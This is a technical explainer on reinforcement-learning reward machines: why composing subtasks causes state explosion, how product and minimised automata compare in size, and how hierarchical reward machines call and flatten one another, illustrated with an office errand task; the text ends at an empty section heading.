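# Hierarchical and compositional reward machines as a remedy for state explosion

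## Reward machines and the task used throughout

A reward machine is a finite automaton that supplies the rewards for a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions to pick in some environment. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. Someone has to write the function that produces the rewards, and the agent usually has no access to its structure. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposed writing this function as a reward machine, which exposes the stages of the task to the agent. Each state of the machine stands for one stage, and events such as "coffee picked up" move the machine from one state to another.

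A simple task needs only a few states, but when a task combines several subtasks, the number of states can grow exponentially. This is called state explosion. The usual remedy is to divide the machine into modules, smaller automata that either call one another (a hierarchy of reward machines) or run in parallel. Whether this makes a task easier to handle depends on whether a person is reading the machine, an agent is learning from it, or an algorithm is trying to reconstruct it from data.

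### Why some rewards need a memory

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of environment states $S$, a set of actions $A$, probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a,s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that how the agent reached the current state does not affect what happens next or what reward it receives.

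In many ordinary tasks, the reward depends on more than the current state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a small office as their example, which Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, lay out as a 12 by 9 grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right. Some cells hold a coffee machine, the mail, an office, or decorations that break if the agent steps on them. In the simplest task, the agent must visit the coffee machine and then the office to receive a reward of 1. The environment state is just the agent's position, which is not enough to determine the reward, because reaching the office gives a reward of 1 only if the agent has already fetched the coffee, and 0 otherwise.

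A programmer could patch this by adding a "carrying coffee" flag to the state. A reward machine generalizes this approach and represents the flags and the rules for changing them as a diagram that others can inspect.

### The definition

In the version that Parac and colleagues give, a reward machine consists of:

- a finite set of states $U$, with an initial state $u_0$;
- a finite set of propositions $\mathcal{P}$, the named events that the machine responds to;
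- a transition function $\delta_u(u, L)$, which gives the next state when the machine is in state $u$ and the propositions in the set $L$ are true;
- a reward function $\delta_r(u, u')$, which gives the reward for moving from $u$ to $u'$;
- an accepting state $u_A$, which marks success, and a rejecting state $u_R$, which marks a failure that the agent cannot undo.

The set $L$, called a label, contains the propositions true at one step. Each edge of the diagram carries a logical formula, such as "coffee and not decoration", which avoids listing a transition for every possible label. The machine follows the edge whose formula the label satisfies, or stays in its current state if there is none. The formulas on edges leaving a state must not overlap, since otherwise one label could allow two transitions. When generating random machines in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues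 (2025) enforce this by giving each edge a proposition and adding its negation to every other edge leaving the same state.

Definitions differ a little between papers. The 2018 original had no final states, and its machine could output a whole reward function at each transition, though a single number is often enough. In the longer *Reward Machines* (2020; journal version 2022), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues added terminal states and attached the reward functions to states rather than transitions. They kept the name "simple reward machine" for the kind that outputs plain numbers, which is enough for everything in the office.

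Because all these variants have finitely many states, they can distinguish histories only by patterns that a regular expression can describe. These include sequences, loops, conditions and prohibitions, but not unbounded counts, such as the number of times the agent has visited a cell.

### From the environment to the machine

A labelling function $L(s,a,s')$ connects the word "coffee" to a cell on the grid. Given one step of the agent, it returns the set of propositions that the step makes true. (The symbol $L$ also denotes the label returned.) Writing this function takes a few lines of code in a gridworld, but it is a hard perception problem when the input is a camera image. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods built on formal languages avoid this problem by reading events from the simulator. Their own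 method trains the labelling function on trajectories with correct labels. Parac and colleagues start from sensors that are sometimes wrong, and have the agent keep a belief about which machine state it is in.

An edge marked "coffee picked up" can be correct in the diagram even if the detector behind it fires at the wrong moment, and a reader can't see that error from the diagram.

A trace is a sequence of labels. Parac and colleagues follow the coffee task through five traces. The machine starts in $u_0$ (no coffee yet), moves to $u_1$ once the agent has coffee, and ends in $u_A$.

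| Time | Cell | Label | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 6) | empty | $u_0$ | – |
| 1 | (3, 6) | coffee | $u_1$ | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 6) | empty | $u_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | (4, 5) | empty | $u_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | office | $u_A$ | 1 |

The agent visits cell (4, 6) twice. It should go left towards the coffee on the first visit and down towards the office on the second. A policy based only on the cell could not get both moves right except by luck. Including the machine state in the policy's input distinguishes the two visits.

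That is the whole trick, and Toro Icarte and colleagues state it formally. Take as the new state a pair $\langle s, u\rangle$, an environment state together with a machine state. When the agent takes action $a$, the environment half changes as it always did, and the machine half follows by rule:

$$p'(\langle s',u'\rangle \mid \langle s,u\rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

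(Once the machine reaches a final state, it stays there.) The reward is Markovian again over these pairs. Any policy earns the same expected return in the combined process as in the original task with its machine, so standard learning algorithms apply without modification. However, the combined process has a larger state space. The office has 108 cells and the reward machine for the coffee task has two non-final states, so a table of values for every pair and each of the four actions has 864 entries, compared with 432 for position alone.

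### The errand task

The running example from here on is a larger task in the same office. The agent must pick up a coffee, a piece of mail and a parcel, and deliver each to its own recipient. It can do these errands in any order and carry several items at once, so it may start one errand before finishing another. It must never touch a decoration. It earns a reward of 1 at the step that completes the last delivery and 0 at every other step. The labelling function is perfect, so any mistake lies in the machine.

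There are seven propositions: three pick-ups, three recipients and the decoration. Each errand alone has three progress states, which for the coffee work like this:

- *not started*, until a label contains the coffee pick-up;
- *held*, until a label contains the coffee's recipient;
- *delivered*, after which nothing more can happen to the coffee.

Meeting the recipient empty-handed doesn't change the task's state. Until the third delivery, reaching a decoration sends the task to the rejecting state from any other state, so an agent that has delivered the coffee can still fail on its way to the parcel. The ban on decorations therefore applies to the whole task and can't be assigned to a single errand.

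Toro Icarte and colleagues tested tasks of nearly this form in their longer paper. In one of their office tasks, the agent must bring coffee and mail to the office without breaking a decoration. Both items go to the same place, so the agent can deliver them in a single visit, and there are only four stages before the end: carrying nothing, coffee only, mail only, or both. In another task, set in a tank of moving coloured balls, the agent must touch red then green, blue then cyan, and magenta then yellow, with the three pairs in any order. The errand task combines the structure of the ball task with the prohibition of the office task.

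A flat machine, meaning one that calls no other machine, needs a separate state for when the agent has delivered the coffee, is holding the mail and has not yet found the parcel. This is because no other combination of progress leaves the same work to do.

### Who reads the machine

The machine's first reader is its designer. Writing a machine by hand takes work, and Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) point out in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* that it can lead to specification errors that cause unintended robot behaviour. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that their formalism does not protect against such errors in general. If a designer forgets to penalise a side effect, the agent will still optimise what the machine rewards. For example, if the designer of the errand task leaves out the decoration edge from one state, an agent in that state will walk through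 the decorations whenever that is the shorter route.

The other reader is a reviewer who checks a machine that an algorithm inferred. The algorithm might have used traces with known outcomes, expert demonstrations, or human judgements about which of two trajectories is better. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers a machine from expert behaviour without access to the reward signal. Shehab and colleagues also work without the labels, recovering both the labelling function and the machine's transitions from sequences of raw environment states.

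A reviewer has more to worry about than a designer, because the evidence may fit more than one machine. Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent if their best policies behave the same way after every history, and they look for the smallest machine in such a class. That machine may not be the one the expert had in mind. Demonstrations can also mislead by showing only some of the allowed behaviour. If the coffee is next to the starting point, for example, every recorded run may pick it up first. Those runs fit a machine that requires coffee first just as well as one that allows any order. Someone who knows the task could spot the difference in the diagram if it is simple enough to read.

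Parac and colleagues call the structure of reward machines interpretable. This is easy to accept for the coffee machine, which has only a few states. But the definition doesn't limit the number of states in $U$, and a machine with a few hundred may not be interpretable.

### Three costs of a large machine

For the reviewer, the natural measure is written size, the number of states and edges on the page, summed over any modules. It is a rough proxy for effort. Seven propositions give 128 possible labels, and the machine must respond correctly to each of them in every state. Formulas compress this to a few edges per state, but the reviewer still has to check each state for missing edges, which are harder to notice than wrong ones.

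The agent learns over pairs of environment state and machine state, so each added machine state adds a full copy of the environment to the space. Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce this burden by reusing experience. After every real step, their algorithm calculates what the same step would have produced in each of the other machine states and learns from those results too. An agent that reaches the office without coffee therefore also learns how to get there when it has coffee. This requires one update per machine state per step. On the hardest office task alone, average running time rose from 2.5 seconds for ordinary learning over pairs to 11.9 seconds. In a Minecraft-like world with ten tasks, it rose from 1.3 minutes to 49.2. But the agent needed far fewer steps in the environment to find good policies, and in the Minecraft-like world ordinary learning made almost no progress. A machine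 with more states therefore requires more computation, but the structure those states expose can greatly reduce the experience the agent needs.

A large machine causes the most difficulty for the algorithm that infers it. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, note that methods that search for the smallest machine commonly scale poorly with the number of states. More recently, Shehab and colleagues quantified one part of the difficulty by proving that trajectories of length $|S| \cdot u_{\max}^2$ contain all the information their method can use, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is the largest number of machine states allowed. For an environment of 108 states, this length is 972 steps if the machine can have at most three states and 3,888 if it can have up to six. Shorter trajectories may suffice, but the bound grows with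 the square of the maximum number of machine states.

Reducing one of these problems does not necessarily reduce the others. If the errand task is split into a coffee module, a mail module and a parcel module, each is small enough for a person to check in a minute or for an algorithm to infer from modest data, but the agent still has to keep track of all three errands at once. After approving each module, the reviewer still has to establish that the errands can overlap freely, that the ban on decorations holds throughout, and that the reward arrives only after the third delivery. None of these properties is visible in any single module, so it is unclear whether dividing the machine reduces the reviewer's work or only moves it to checking how the modules combine.

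## Why combining subtasks multiplies states

Each errand in the office task has three progress states. The agent can interleave the errands freely, so every combination of those states can occur. Three errands give $3^3 = 27$ combinations, and ten would give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. The product construction, the standard method for building a flat machine out of smaller ones, creates one state for each combination.

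### The product construction

Start with only the coffee and mail modules. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, define the product for any number of automata. For two it works like this:

1. Create a state for every pair $(u_c, u_m)$ of a coffee state and a mail state. With three states each, that makes nine pairs.
2. Start in the pair of initial states, (not started, not started).
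3. When a label $L$ arrives, move each half by its own rule: $\delta((u_c,u_m),L) = (\delta_c(u_c,L),\, \delta_m(u_m,L))$.
4. Mark a pair as accepting if both halves are accepting. Here only (delivered, delivered) qualifies.

The product accepts exactly the traces that both modules accept. An automaton's language is the set of traces it accepts, so the product's language is the intersection of the two modules' languages.

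When a label concerns only the mail, the coffee half of the state does not change. Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025) combine reward machines in the same way in *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information*, and call this parallel composition. The combined machine gives its reward when it enters the accepting pair.

Suppose the agent picks up the mail, picks up the coffee, delivers the coffee and then delivers the mail. Each state of the product pairs the coffee's status with the mail's, where N means not started, H means held and D means delivered. The product moves through (N, N), (N, H), (H, H), (D, H) and (D, D). The state (H, H) exists because the agent may start one errand before finishing the other.

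The parcel module turns the nine pairs into 27 triples. The ban on decorations could be a fourth module with two states, "intact" and "broken", which would give the product 54 states. But the agent can't earn any reward after breaking a decoration, so the 27 combinations containing "broken" all merge into the single rejecting state. The full flat machine has 28 states, one more than it would have without the ban. Another errand would triple the number of combinations.

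### Sequence adds, "in any order" multiplies

Now suppose the agent has to finish the coffee errand before the mail errand counts, and the mail before the parcel. The end of one errand is then the start of the next, so the machine is a chain of $2 \cdot 3 + 1 = 7$ states. Ten errands in sequence need 21 states. In the chain, an agent holding the mail must already have delivered the coffee and can't have started on the parcel, so the state of the mail errand fixes the state of the other two. In the any-order task, the coffee errand can be in any of its states while the agent holds the mail.

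Sequences need this few states only when the end of each subtask is unambiguous. According to *Quotient Complexity of Regular Languages* (Brzozowski, 2009), an automaton for one language followed by another can need as many as $m2^n - 2^{n-1}$ states, where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of states in the two languages' automata. For two three-state automata that is 20, more than twice the size of their product. The growth is exponential when a trace could be split at several points, because the automaton must then track every possible start of the second part at once. The errands avoid this problem because a delivery happens at one identifiable step.

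Forbidding interleaving doesn't remove the growth either. If the agent can carry only one item at a time but can still choose the order, a state consists of the set of delivered items plus the item in hand, if any. That leaves 20 of the 27 combinations.

The smallest case is a subtask that takes a single event, such as touching a ball. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) points out that $N$ such subtasks need one state for each subset of completed subtasks, or $2^N$ states, and that the agent may have to explore up to $N!$ orders to find the best one. Ten subtasks have 1,024 states and 3,628,800 orders. There are far more orders than states because each order is a path through the machine, and paths that complete the same subtasks in different orders lead to the same state.

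If events come one at a time, the pick-ups and deliveries for the three errands can happen in 90 orders. Each order passes through only seven of the 27 states, so an agent that has settled on a good one uses a small part of the machine. But the agent has to compare many orders first, and a reviewer has to check all 27 states whichever order it chooses.

### When all the combinations are necessary

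A smaller machine may accept the same traces as a product automaton, but in the worst case none exists. According to Brzozowski, Rabin and Scott observed the upper bound of $mn$ states for intersection in 1957. He also reports that Maslov stated in 1970, without proof, that a pair of languages reaches the same bound for union. Yu, Zhuang and Salomaa used similar languages for intersection in 1994.

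In their example, traces contain only the letters $a$ and $b$. One automaton accepts if the number of $a$'s is divisible by $m$, and the other accepts if the number of $b$'s is divisible by $n$. To accept exactly the traces that satisfy both conditions, a machine has to store both remainders, because every pair can occur and, for any two different pairs, some continuation leads to acceptance from only one of them.

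The same argument shows that the errand task needs all 27 states. Any two different combinations differ on at least one errand, such as the coffee. Suppose the agent completes the mail and parcel errands from both. If the coffee was already delivered in one combination, only that run has now succeeded. If the coffee was held in one and not started in the other, a visit to its recipient completes only the first run. For any two states, some sequence of events therefore completes the task from one but not the other, so no two can be merged.

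Reaching the bound of $mn$ can also make the task itself long. Ang and Shallit (2009), in *Length of the Shortest Word in the Intersection of Regular Languages*, construct automata for which the shortest trace that both accept has $mn - 1$ steps. With two ten-state automata, an agent may therefore need at least 99 steps to succeed for the first time. The errands are a much shorter task, since six well-chosen events complete all three.

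### A shared desk reduces 27 states to 9

Suppose all three items go to the same desk, and one visit delivers everything the agent is carrying. The modules still have three states each, and the agent can still reach all 27 combinations, but most of these combinations are now redundant.

An agent that hasn't yet fetched the parcel must bring it to the desk later, and will then also hand over any coffee it still holds. Whether it has already delivered the coffee doesn't affect the remaining work or reward, so "held" and "delivered" are equivalent as long as some item is still to be fetched. Once the agent has fetched everything, only whether it still holds anything matters.

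| Items still to fetch | States after merging | Combinations merged into each |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 3 | 2 |
| One | 3 | 4 |
| None, at least one held | 1 | 7 |
| None, all delivered | 1 | 1 |

The merged machine has nine states, which between them cover the 27 combinations. (The rejecting state is again extra.)

An algorithm can find these merges automatically. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) names two standard minimisation algorithms, Moore's and Hopcroft's. For $|S|$ states, Moore's takes time proportional to $|S|^2$ and Hopcroft's to $|S| \log |S|$. Moore's algorithm starts by grouping states together as equivalent and splits a group when it finds a difference. For the desk task, it first separates the accepting state from the other 26. Next it splits off the seven of those 26 from which a visit to the desk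 leads to acceptance, which are the states with nothing left to fetch. It then divides the remaining 19 by which pick-ups lead into the group of seven, until there is one group for each set of missing items. Further rounds produce no splits.

The merging also depends on the rewards. If the agent earned 1 for delivering the coffee, 2 for the mail and 4 for the parcel, it would earn the coffee reward by visiting the desk while holding the coffee, but not after delivering it. "Held" and "delivered" would no longer be equivalent, and the machine would need all 27 states again. A designer who adds intermediate rewards to help the agent learn can therefore increase the minimum number of states without changing which runs count as successful.

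Nine states is far below the bound, but even with the shared desk, the number of states still roughly doubles with each item because the agent can fetch the items in any order. The growth stops only if the items also come from one shelf, where the agent picks them all up together. All the modules then change state at the same time, so three states are enough for any number of items.

| Arrangement of $k$ errands | Progress states | $k=3$ | $k=10$ |
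|---|---|---|---|
| One shelf and one desk | $3$ | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sequence | $2k+1$ | 7 | 21 |
| Any order, one shared desk | $2^k+1$ | 9 | 1,025 |
| Any order, one item carried at a time | $2^k + k2^{k-1}$ | 20 | 6,144 |
| Any order, freely interleaved | $3^k$ | 27 | 59,049 |

All five arrangements use the same three-state modules, so state explosion comes from the subtasks being independent, meaning that progress on one doesn't restrict progress on the others. Partly dependent subtasks can produce machines of intermediate sizes. Brzozowski reports a theorem by Hricko, Jirásková and Szabari that, for any $m$ and $n$ of at least 2, combining two languages whose smallest automata have $m$ and $n$ states can require an automaton of any size from 1 to $mn$, depending on the languages. A designer therefore can't determine how large the flat machine has to be from the sizes of the modules alone.

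### The number of edges

The number of transitions in a flat machine can grow faster than the number of states. Without formulas, each state needs one entry for each of the $2^{|\mathcal{P}|}$ labels. The errand task with separate recipients has 128 labels and 26 non-final states, so its table needs 3,328 entries. Ten errands have 21 propositions, so each state would need more than two million entries.

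Formulas on the edges reduce this considerably. In the initial state of the three-errand machine, each of the three pick-ups may or may not occur at the next step, so there are seven ways to make progress, plus one edge for the decorations. The whole machine has 124 edges, a little under five per non-final state, whereas the three modules drawn separately have two edges each. In general, $k$ errands need $5^k - 1$ edges if events can coincide, or nearly ten million for ten errands. The formulas also get longer because they must not overlap. For example, the formula for picking up only the coffee must exclude picking up the mail, picking up the parcel and touching a decoration.

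Software can compress the transitions further with binary decision diagrams, which test one proposition at a time and share identical branches. De Giacomo and colleagues use MONA, which stores transitions this way but lists the states one by one. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) builds on ltlfsynt, which also stores transitions as decision diagrams. These diagrams save memory, but they don't reduce the number of states in the reward machine or the size of the agent's value tables.

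### Growth from short formulas

Some designers prefer to write a task as a formula and let software build the automaton. Linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf, extends ordinary logic with operators such as "next" ($\bigcirc$), "eventually" ($\Diamond$) and "always" ($\Box$). If $c$ is the coffee pick-up and $r_c$ its recipient, the coffee errand is

$$\Diamond(c \wedge \bigcirc \Diamond r_c),$$

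which requires the agent to pick up the coffee at some step and reach the recipient at some later step. The errand task joins three such clauses with "and" and adds $\Box \neg d$, where $d$ is the decoration. Each additional errand lengthens the formula by one clause and triples the progress states. A designer can therefore write a very large machine in a few lines without noticing.

According to *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019), large specifications from applications tend to be conjunctions of many small formulas. The paper's method converts each formula into a minimal automaton, then combines the automata. Minimising each automaton keeps it small but can't prevent the product from growing when the automata are independent.

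Conjunction also multiplies the examples that describe a task. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) builds a set of minimal positive traces for certain formulas. For "A and B", it merges the traces of A and B in every way that preserves the order within each, including merges where both advance in the same step. Ignoring the decorations, two errands have 13 such traces and three have 409.

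The worst case for LTLf is much larger than $3^k$. De Giacomo and colleagues cite the general result that the automaton's size is at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula, on the order of $2^{2^n}$. The second exponential arises, for example, when an agent types a code of $n$ binary digits at each door and earns its reward only if the code at the exit matches an earlier one. The formula stays short because it can compare codes digit by digit. But the automaton must store which of the $2^n$ possible codes have appeared, and there are $2^{2^n}$ possible sets of codes. With five digits, there are 32 codes and over four billion sets.

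An automaton that read the same trace backwards would read the exit code first, and would only need to store that code while looking for a match. *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020) relies on this asymmetry. The minimal automaton for the reversed traces is at most exponential in the length of the formula, even when the forward automaton is doubly exponential. A reward machine can't read the trace backwards because it has to issue rewards as events happen.

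De Giacomo and colleagues say that the doubly exponential case is rare in practice and that the translation scales well, but their experiments show how quickly products become unmanageable. Their tool performs synthesis, which means computing a strategy that satisfies a formula whatever the environment does, and it multiplies the automata of successive goals together. Given an hour per instance on a laptop, it handled 25 of 30 goals for a six-bit counter and 19 for an eight-bit counter, but none for a nine-bit counter. The hour covered solving for the strategy as well as building the automata, so the number of states only partly explains the failures.

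### What happens to flat machines in practice

The most direct evidence of state explosion in reward machines comes from Levina and colleagues. In their Delivery task, an agent on a 10 by 10 grid brings two to eight boxes to a station, one at a time and in any order. Each run was limited to 16 GiB of memory, 40 hours and a million steps. Flat machines for more than five boxes exceeded the memory limit.

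This result somewhat overstates the problem because the flat machines are not minimal. The program that generates them creates separate states for different completion orders. With two boxes, it creates one state for carrying box 2 after delivering box 1 and another for carrying box 1 after delivering box 2, although in both cases the agent only has to walk to the station. If the larger machines follow the same pattern, six boxes require 3,193 non-final states, but merging equivalent states would leave 126. Even 3,193 states seem too few to fill the memory, because a table of values for that many machine states, 100 cells and four actions has about 1.3 million entries, or roughly ten megabytes. The way the software built or stored the machines probably contributed to the failure.

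Merging duplicate states delays state explosion but does not prevent it. Levina and colleagues also tested agenda machines, which label each state with the remaining subtasks and so merge states that differ only in the order in which earlier subtasks were completed. Running times still grew exponentially for the methods that simulate experience in every machine state. On the flat machines, these methods exceeded the time limit in large tasks.

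Ordinary learning over pairs of environment state and machine state also took exponentially longer in the gridworlds, as its tables grew. In the two continuous environments, its running time barely changed because a neural network of fixed size replaced the table. But a fixed network doesn't make the task easier to learn, and ordinary learning failed when a simulated two-legged robot had to reach either three or four positions in any order.

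## Reward machines that call other reward machines

An ordinary reward machine moves along an edge when a particular event occurs. In the hierarchies that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues proposed, an edge can also call another machine, and the calling machine moves along that edge once the called machine reaches its accepting state. A designer can then define a subtask once and call it wherever the task needs it, as a programmer calls a function. A flat machine would need a separate copy of the subtask's states in each of those places.

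In slides on the work, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues break down "make a cake" into a hierarchy of machines. The top machine requires batter, sweetened milk and a final mixing. Sweetened milk requires milk and sugar, milk requires a bucket, and a bucket requires iron. Their experiments use a grid called CraftWorld with 13 such tasks, several of which are parts of others. For example, the book and map tasks both use the machine for making paper.

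### Calls, contexts and the leaf

A hierarchy is a set of reward machines that share one set of propositions. One of them, the root, represents the whole task. Each machine's transition function $\varphi$ now takes three arguments, and $\varphi(u, u', M_j)$ is the formula that a label must satisfy for the machine to go from $u$ to $u'$ by calling $M_j$. This formula is called the *context* of the call.

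The set also contains a machine called the leaf, $M_\top$. Its only state is an accepting state, so it returns control as soon as another machine calls it. An ordinary edge marked "coffee" becomes a call to the leaf with the context "coffee", which lets the same rules cover events and subtasks.

The height of a machine is the largest number of nested calls between it and the leaf. The leaf has height 0, and a flat machine, which calls only the leaf, has height 1. The cake machine has height 4, because it calls the machine for sweetened milk, which calls the one for milk, which calls the one for the bucket.

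The BOOK task is small enough to follow in full. The agent has to make paper and leather in either order and then visit one last place. Making paper takes an event $p$ followed by an event $w$, and making leather takes an event $\ell$ followed by the same $w$. The last place produces the event $b$. The PAPER and LEATHER machines have three states each (start, halfway, done). The root, which Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also draw on their poster, has five:

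| From | To | Machine called | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$, nothing made | $u_1$, paper made | PAPER | not $\ell$ |
| $u_0$, nothing made | $u_2$, leather made | LEATHER | true |
| $u_1$, paper made | $u_3$, both made | LEATHER | true |
| $u_2$, leather made | $u_3$, both made | PAPER | true |
| $u_3$, both made | $u_A$, accepting | leaf | $b$ |

The context "not $\ell$" on the first edge ensures that if $p$ and $\ell$ occur at the same step, LEATHER starts and $p$ has no effect. Without it, that label could start either machine. In CraftWorld, $p$ and $\ell$ never occur together because the agent only observes the cell it is standing on. Two propositions can occur together in WaterWorld, the tank of coloured balls, where the agent may touch two balls at once.

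### When a call starts

Three of the four calls in BOOK have the context "true", which every label satisfies, even an empty one. If the context alone determined when a call starts, the hierarchy would enter LEATHER at the first step, before the agent had done anything. So a call starts only if the label also triggers a first transition inside the called machine.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues capture this with an *exit condition*, the formula that a label must satisfy for the hierarchy to leave its current position. For machine $M_i$ in state $u$, with $\Phi$ standing for the contexts collected on the way down, it is

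$$\xi_{i,u,\Phi} = \begin{cases} \Phi & \text{if } M_i \text{ is the leaf} \\ \bigvee_{(v,\,M_j)} \xi_{j,\,u_j^0,\,\Phi \wedge \varphi_i(u,v,M_j)} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where the disjunction runs over all calls that leave $u$, and $u_j^0$ is the initial state of $M_j$. In words: follow each call down to the leaf, join the contexts along the way with "and", and join the results for the different calls with "or".

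At the start of BOOK, the call to PAPER contributes $\neg \ell \wedge p$ and the call to LEATHER contributes $\ell$, so the exit condition is $(\neg \ell \wedge p) \vee \ell$. A label that doesn't satisfy this condition leaves the hierarchy in its current state.

In a hierarchy with more levels, one event can start several machines in the same step. If the agent collects iron when the cake's batter is ready, the root calls the machine for sweetened milk, which calls the machine for milk, which calls the machine for the bucket. Someone reading the root has to look three machines down to learn that iron triggers these calls.

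### Processing one label

A flat machine only has to store its current state, but a hierarchy must also store which calls are in progress and where each one returns. It stores these on a *call stack*, with the most recent call on top. The configuration is everything stored at one moment: the active machine, its current state, the accumulated context and the stack. Execution starts with the root machine in its initial state, the context "true" and an empty stack.

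For each label, the hierarchy applies one of three rules:

1. If the active machine is in an accepting state and the stack isn't empty, take the top call off the stack and move the caller to the state at the end of the calling edge. Repeat if the caller has now finished too.
2. If the label satisfies the context of a call and the exit condition of the called machine's initial state, put the call on the stack and continue inside the called machine with the same label, until the leaf is reached.
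3. Otherwise, change nothing.

The first rule passes on an empty signal instead of the label. This signal satisfies no formula, so a label that completes the paper can't also trigger the root's next edge. The accumulated context resets to "true" after every move, so it constrains only the step at which a call starts.

Here is a run of BOOK in which the agent makes the paper first and spends one step on an unmarked cell.

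| Label | Active machine afterwards | State | Call stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | root | $u_0$ | empty |
| $\{p\}$ | PAPER | halfway | PAPER, returning to $u_1$ |
| $\{w\}$ | root | $u_1$ | empty |
| $\{\}$ | root | $u_1$ | empty |
| $\{\ell\}$ | LEATHER | halfway | LEATHER, returning to $u_3$ |
| $\{w\}$ | root | $u_3$ | empty |
| $\{b\}$ | root | $u_A$ | empty |

The label $\{p\}$ takes several applications of the rules. It satisfies "not $\ell$" and would move PAPER out of its initial state, so rule 2 puts the call to PAPER on the stack. Inside PAPER, the edge marked $p$ calls the leaf, so rule 2 applies again. The leaf accepts immediately, and rule 1 removes it from the stack and moves PAPER to its halfway state. PAPER hasn't finished, so processing stops there. The label $\{w\}$ moves PAPER to its accepting state, and rule 1 returns control to the root in the same step.

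Suppose instead that $\ell$ occurs right after $p$. PAPER is active and has no edge for $\ell$, so rule 3 applies and the configuration doesn't change. The root's edges don't apply while PAPER is running, so the agent will have to produce $\ell$ again after finishing the paper.

### Events decide which machine runs

An agent that sets out to make paper may come across $\ell$ on the way. The hierarchy then starts LEATHER regardless of the agent's plan, and the agent has to switch to making leather.

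This is one of two differences that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues point out between their hierarchies and the hierarchical abstract machines that Parr and Russell introduced in 1997. Those machines are also finite automata that call one another, but they direct what the agent does, so the agent's own choices determine which one is running. They cannot interrupt a choice that events have made obsolete. Andre and Russell added interruption in a programmable version in 2000. The other difference is that hierarchical abstract machines have no reward functions. They describe how to act, and the reward comes from the environment, whereas a hierarchy of reward machines describes what counts as success.

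### What the formalism rules out

No machine may call itself, either directly or through other machines. Each machine can therefore appear on the stack only once, so the stack has a maximum depth and the number of configurations is finite. This means a hierarchy can express only the tasks that a flat machine can, though it can express some of them more briefly. If recursion were allowed, the stack could grow without limit, and no finite automaton could represent all the configurations.

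When any machine in the hierarchy reaches a rejecting state, the whole task fails. A designer therefore can't write a root machine that calls one module for getting leather and then calls another if the first rejects. A failure that shouldn't end the task has to be an ordinary edge within the module, for instance one that leads back to an earlier state.

The task's reward is the root's reward. Called machines have their own reward functions, which help train a policy for each module but are not part of the task. This limits where a designer can place intermediate rewards. The root crosses an edge only when the call on that edge returns, so it can reward the agent for delivering a coffee but not for picking one up inside the module.

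The hierarchy as a whole must also be deterministic. From any state, a label may not enable two calls that lead to different states, or calls to two different machines that lead to the same state. Whether it does depends on the exit conditions of the called machines as well as on the contexts in the caller. If a designer gives both PAPER and LEATHER an alternative first event $x$, the root of BOOK becomes nondeterministic, although nobody has edited it. (Checking for such clashes has a cost of its own.)

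### Turning a hierarchy into a flat machine

Every hierarchy of this kind has an equivalent flat machine, which accepts the same traces, rejects the same traces and leaves the same ones undecided. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove this with an algorithm that builds the flat machine from the bottom up. It first flattens the machines of height 2, which call only flat machines, then those of height 3, and so on up to the root. For each machine it does the following:

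1. Keep all the machine's states, and all edges that call the leaf.
2. Replace each remaining edge, from $u$ to $u'$, with a fresh copy of the machine it calls. State $u$ takes the place of the copy's initial state and $u'$ takes the place of its accepting state, so only the states in between are new.
3. Add the context of the call to the formulas on the edges that lead from $u$ into the copy.

A flat machine has no stack, so each calling edge needs its own copy of the called machine. In BOOK, the event $w$ takes a half-finished paper to "paper made" if the agent started with the paper, and to "both made" if it had already finished the leather. The hierarchy uses one halfway state for both cases and looks up the return address on the stack. The flat machine needs a separate halfway state for each case.

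The third step would go wrong if a module had an edge back to its initial state. For example, a coffee module might return from *held* to *not started* when the agent spills the coffee. In the hierarchy, the agent is then still inside the coffee call, and the context no longer matters because it applied only when the call began. If the module were flattened as it is, the spill would lead back to the caller's state $u$, where the context would apply again and the agent could start a different errand. To avoid this, the algorithm first gives such a module a second initial state with the same outgoing edges, and redirects all returning edges to this second state.

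Flattening a call to a module with $n$ states adds $n - 2$ states, since two of the module's states coincide with states of the caller. The root of BOOK has five states and makes four calls to three-state modules, so flattening gives $5 + 4 \cdot 1 = 9$ states. The algorithm doesn't minimize the number of states. In the flattened BOOK, one state is for being halfway through making the leather after the paper is made, and another is for being halfway through making the paper after the leather is made. Both move to "both made" on $w$, so they can be merged, which leaves eight states. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues leave the general question of how far a flattened machine can shrink to future work.

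### Thirty states or 1,025

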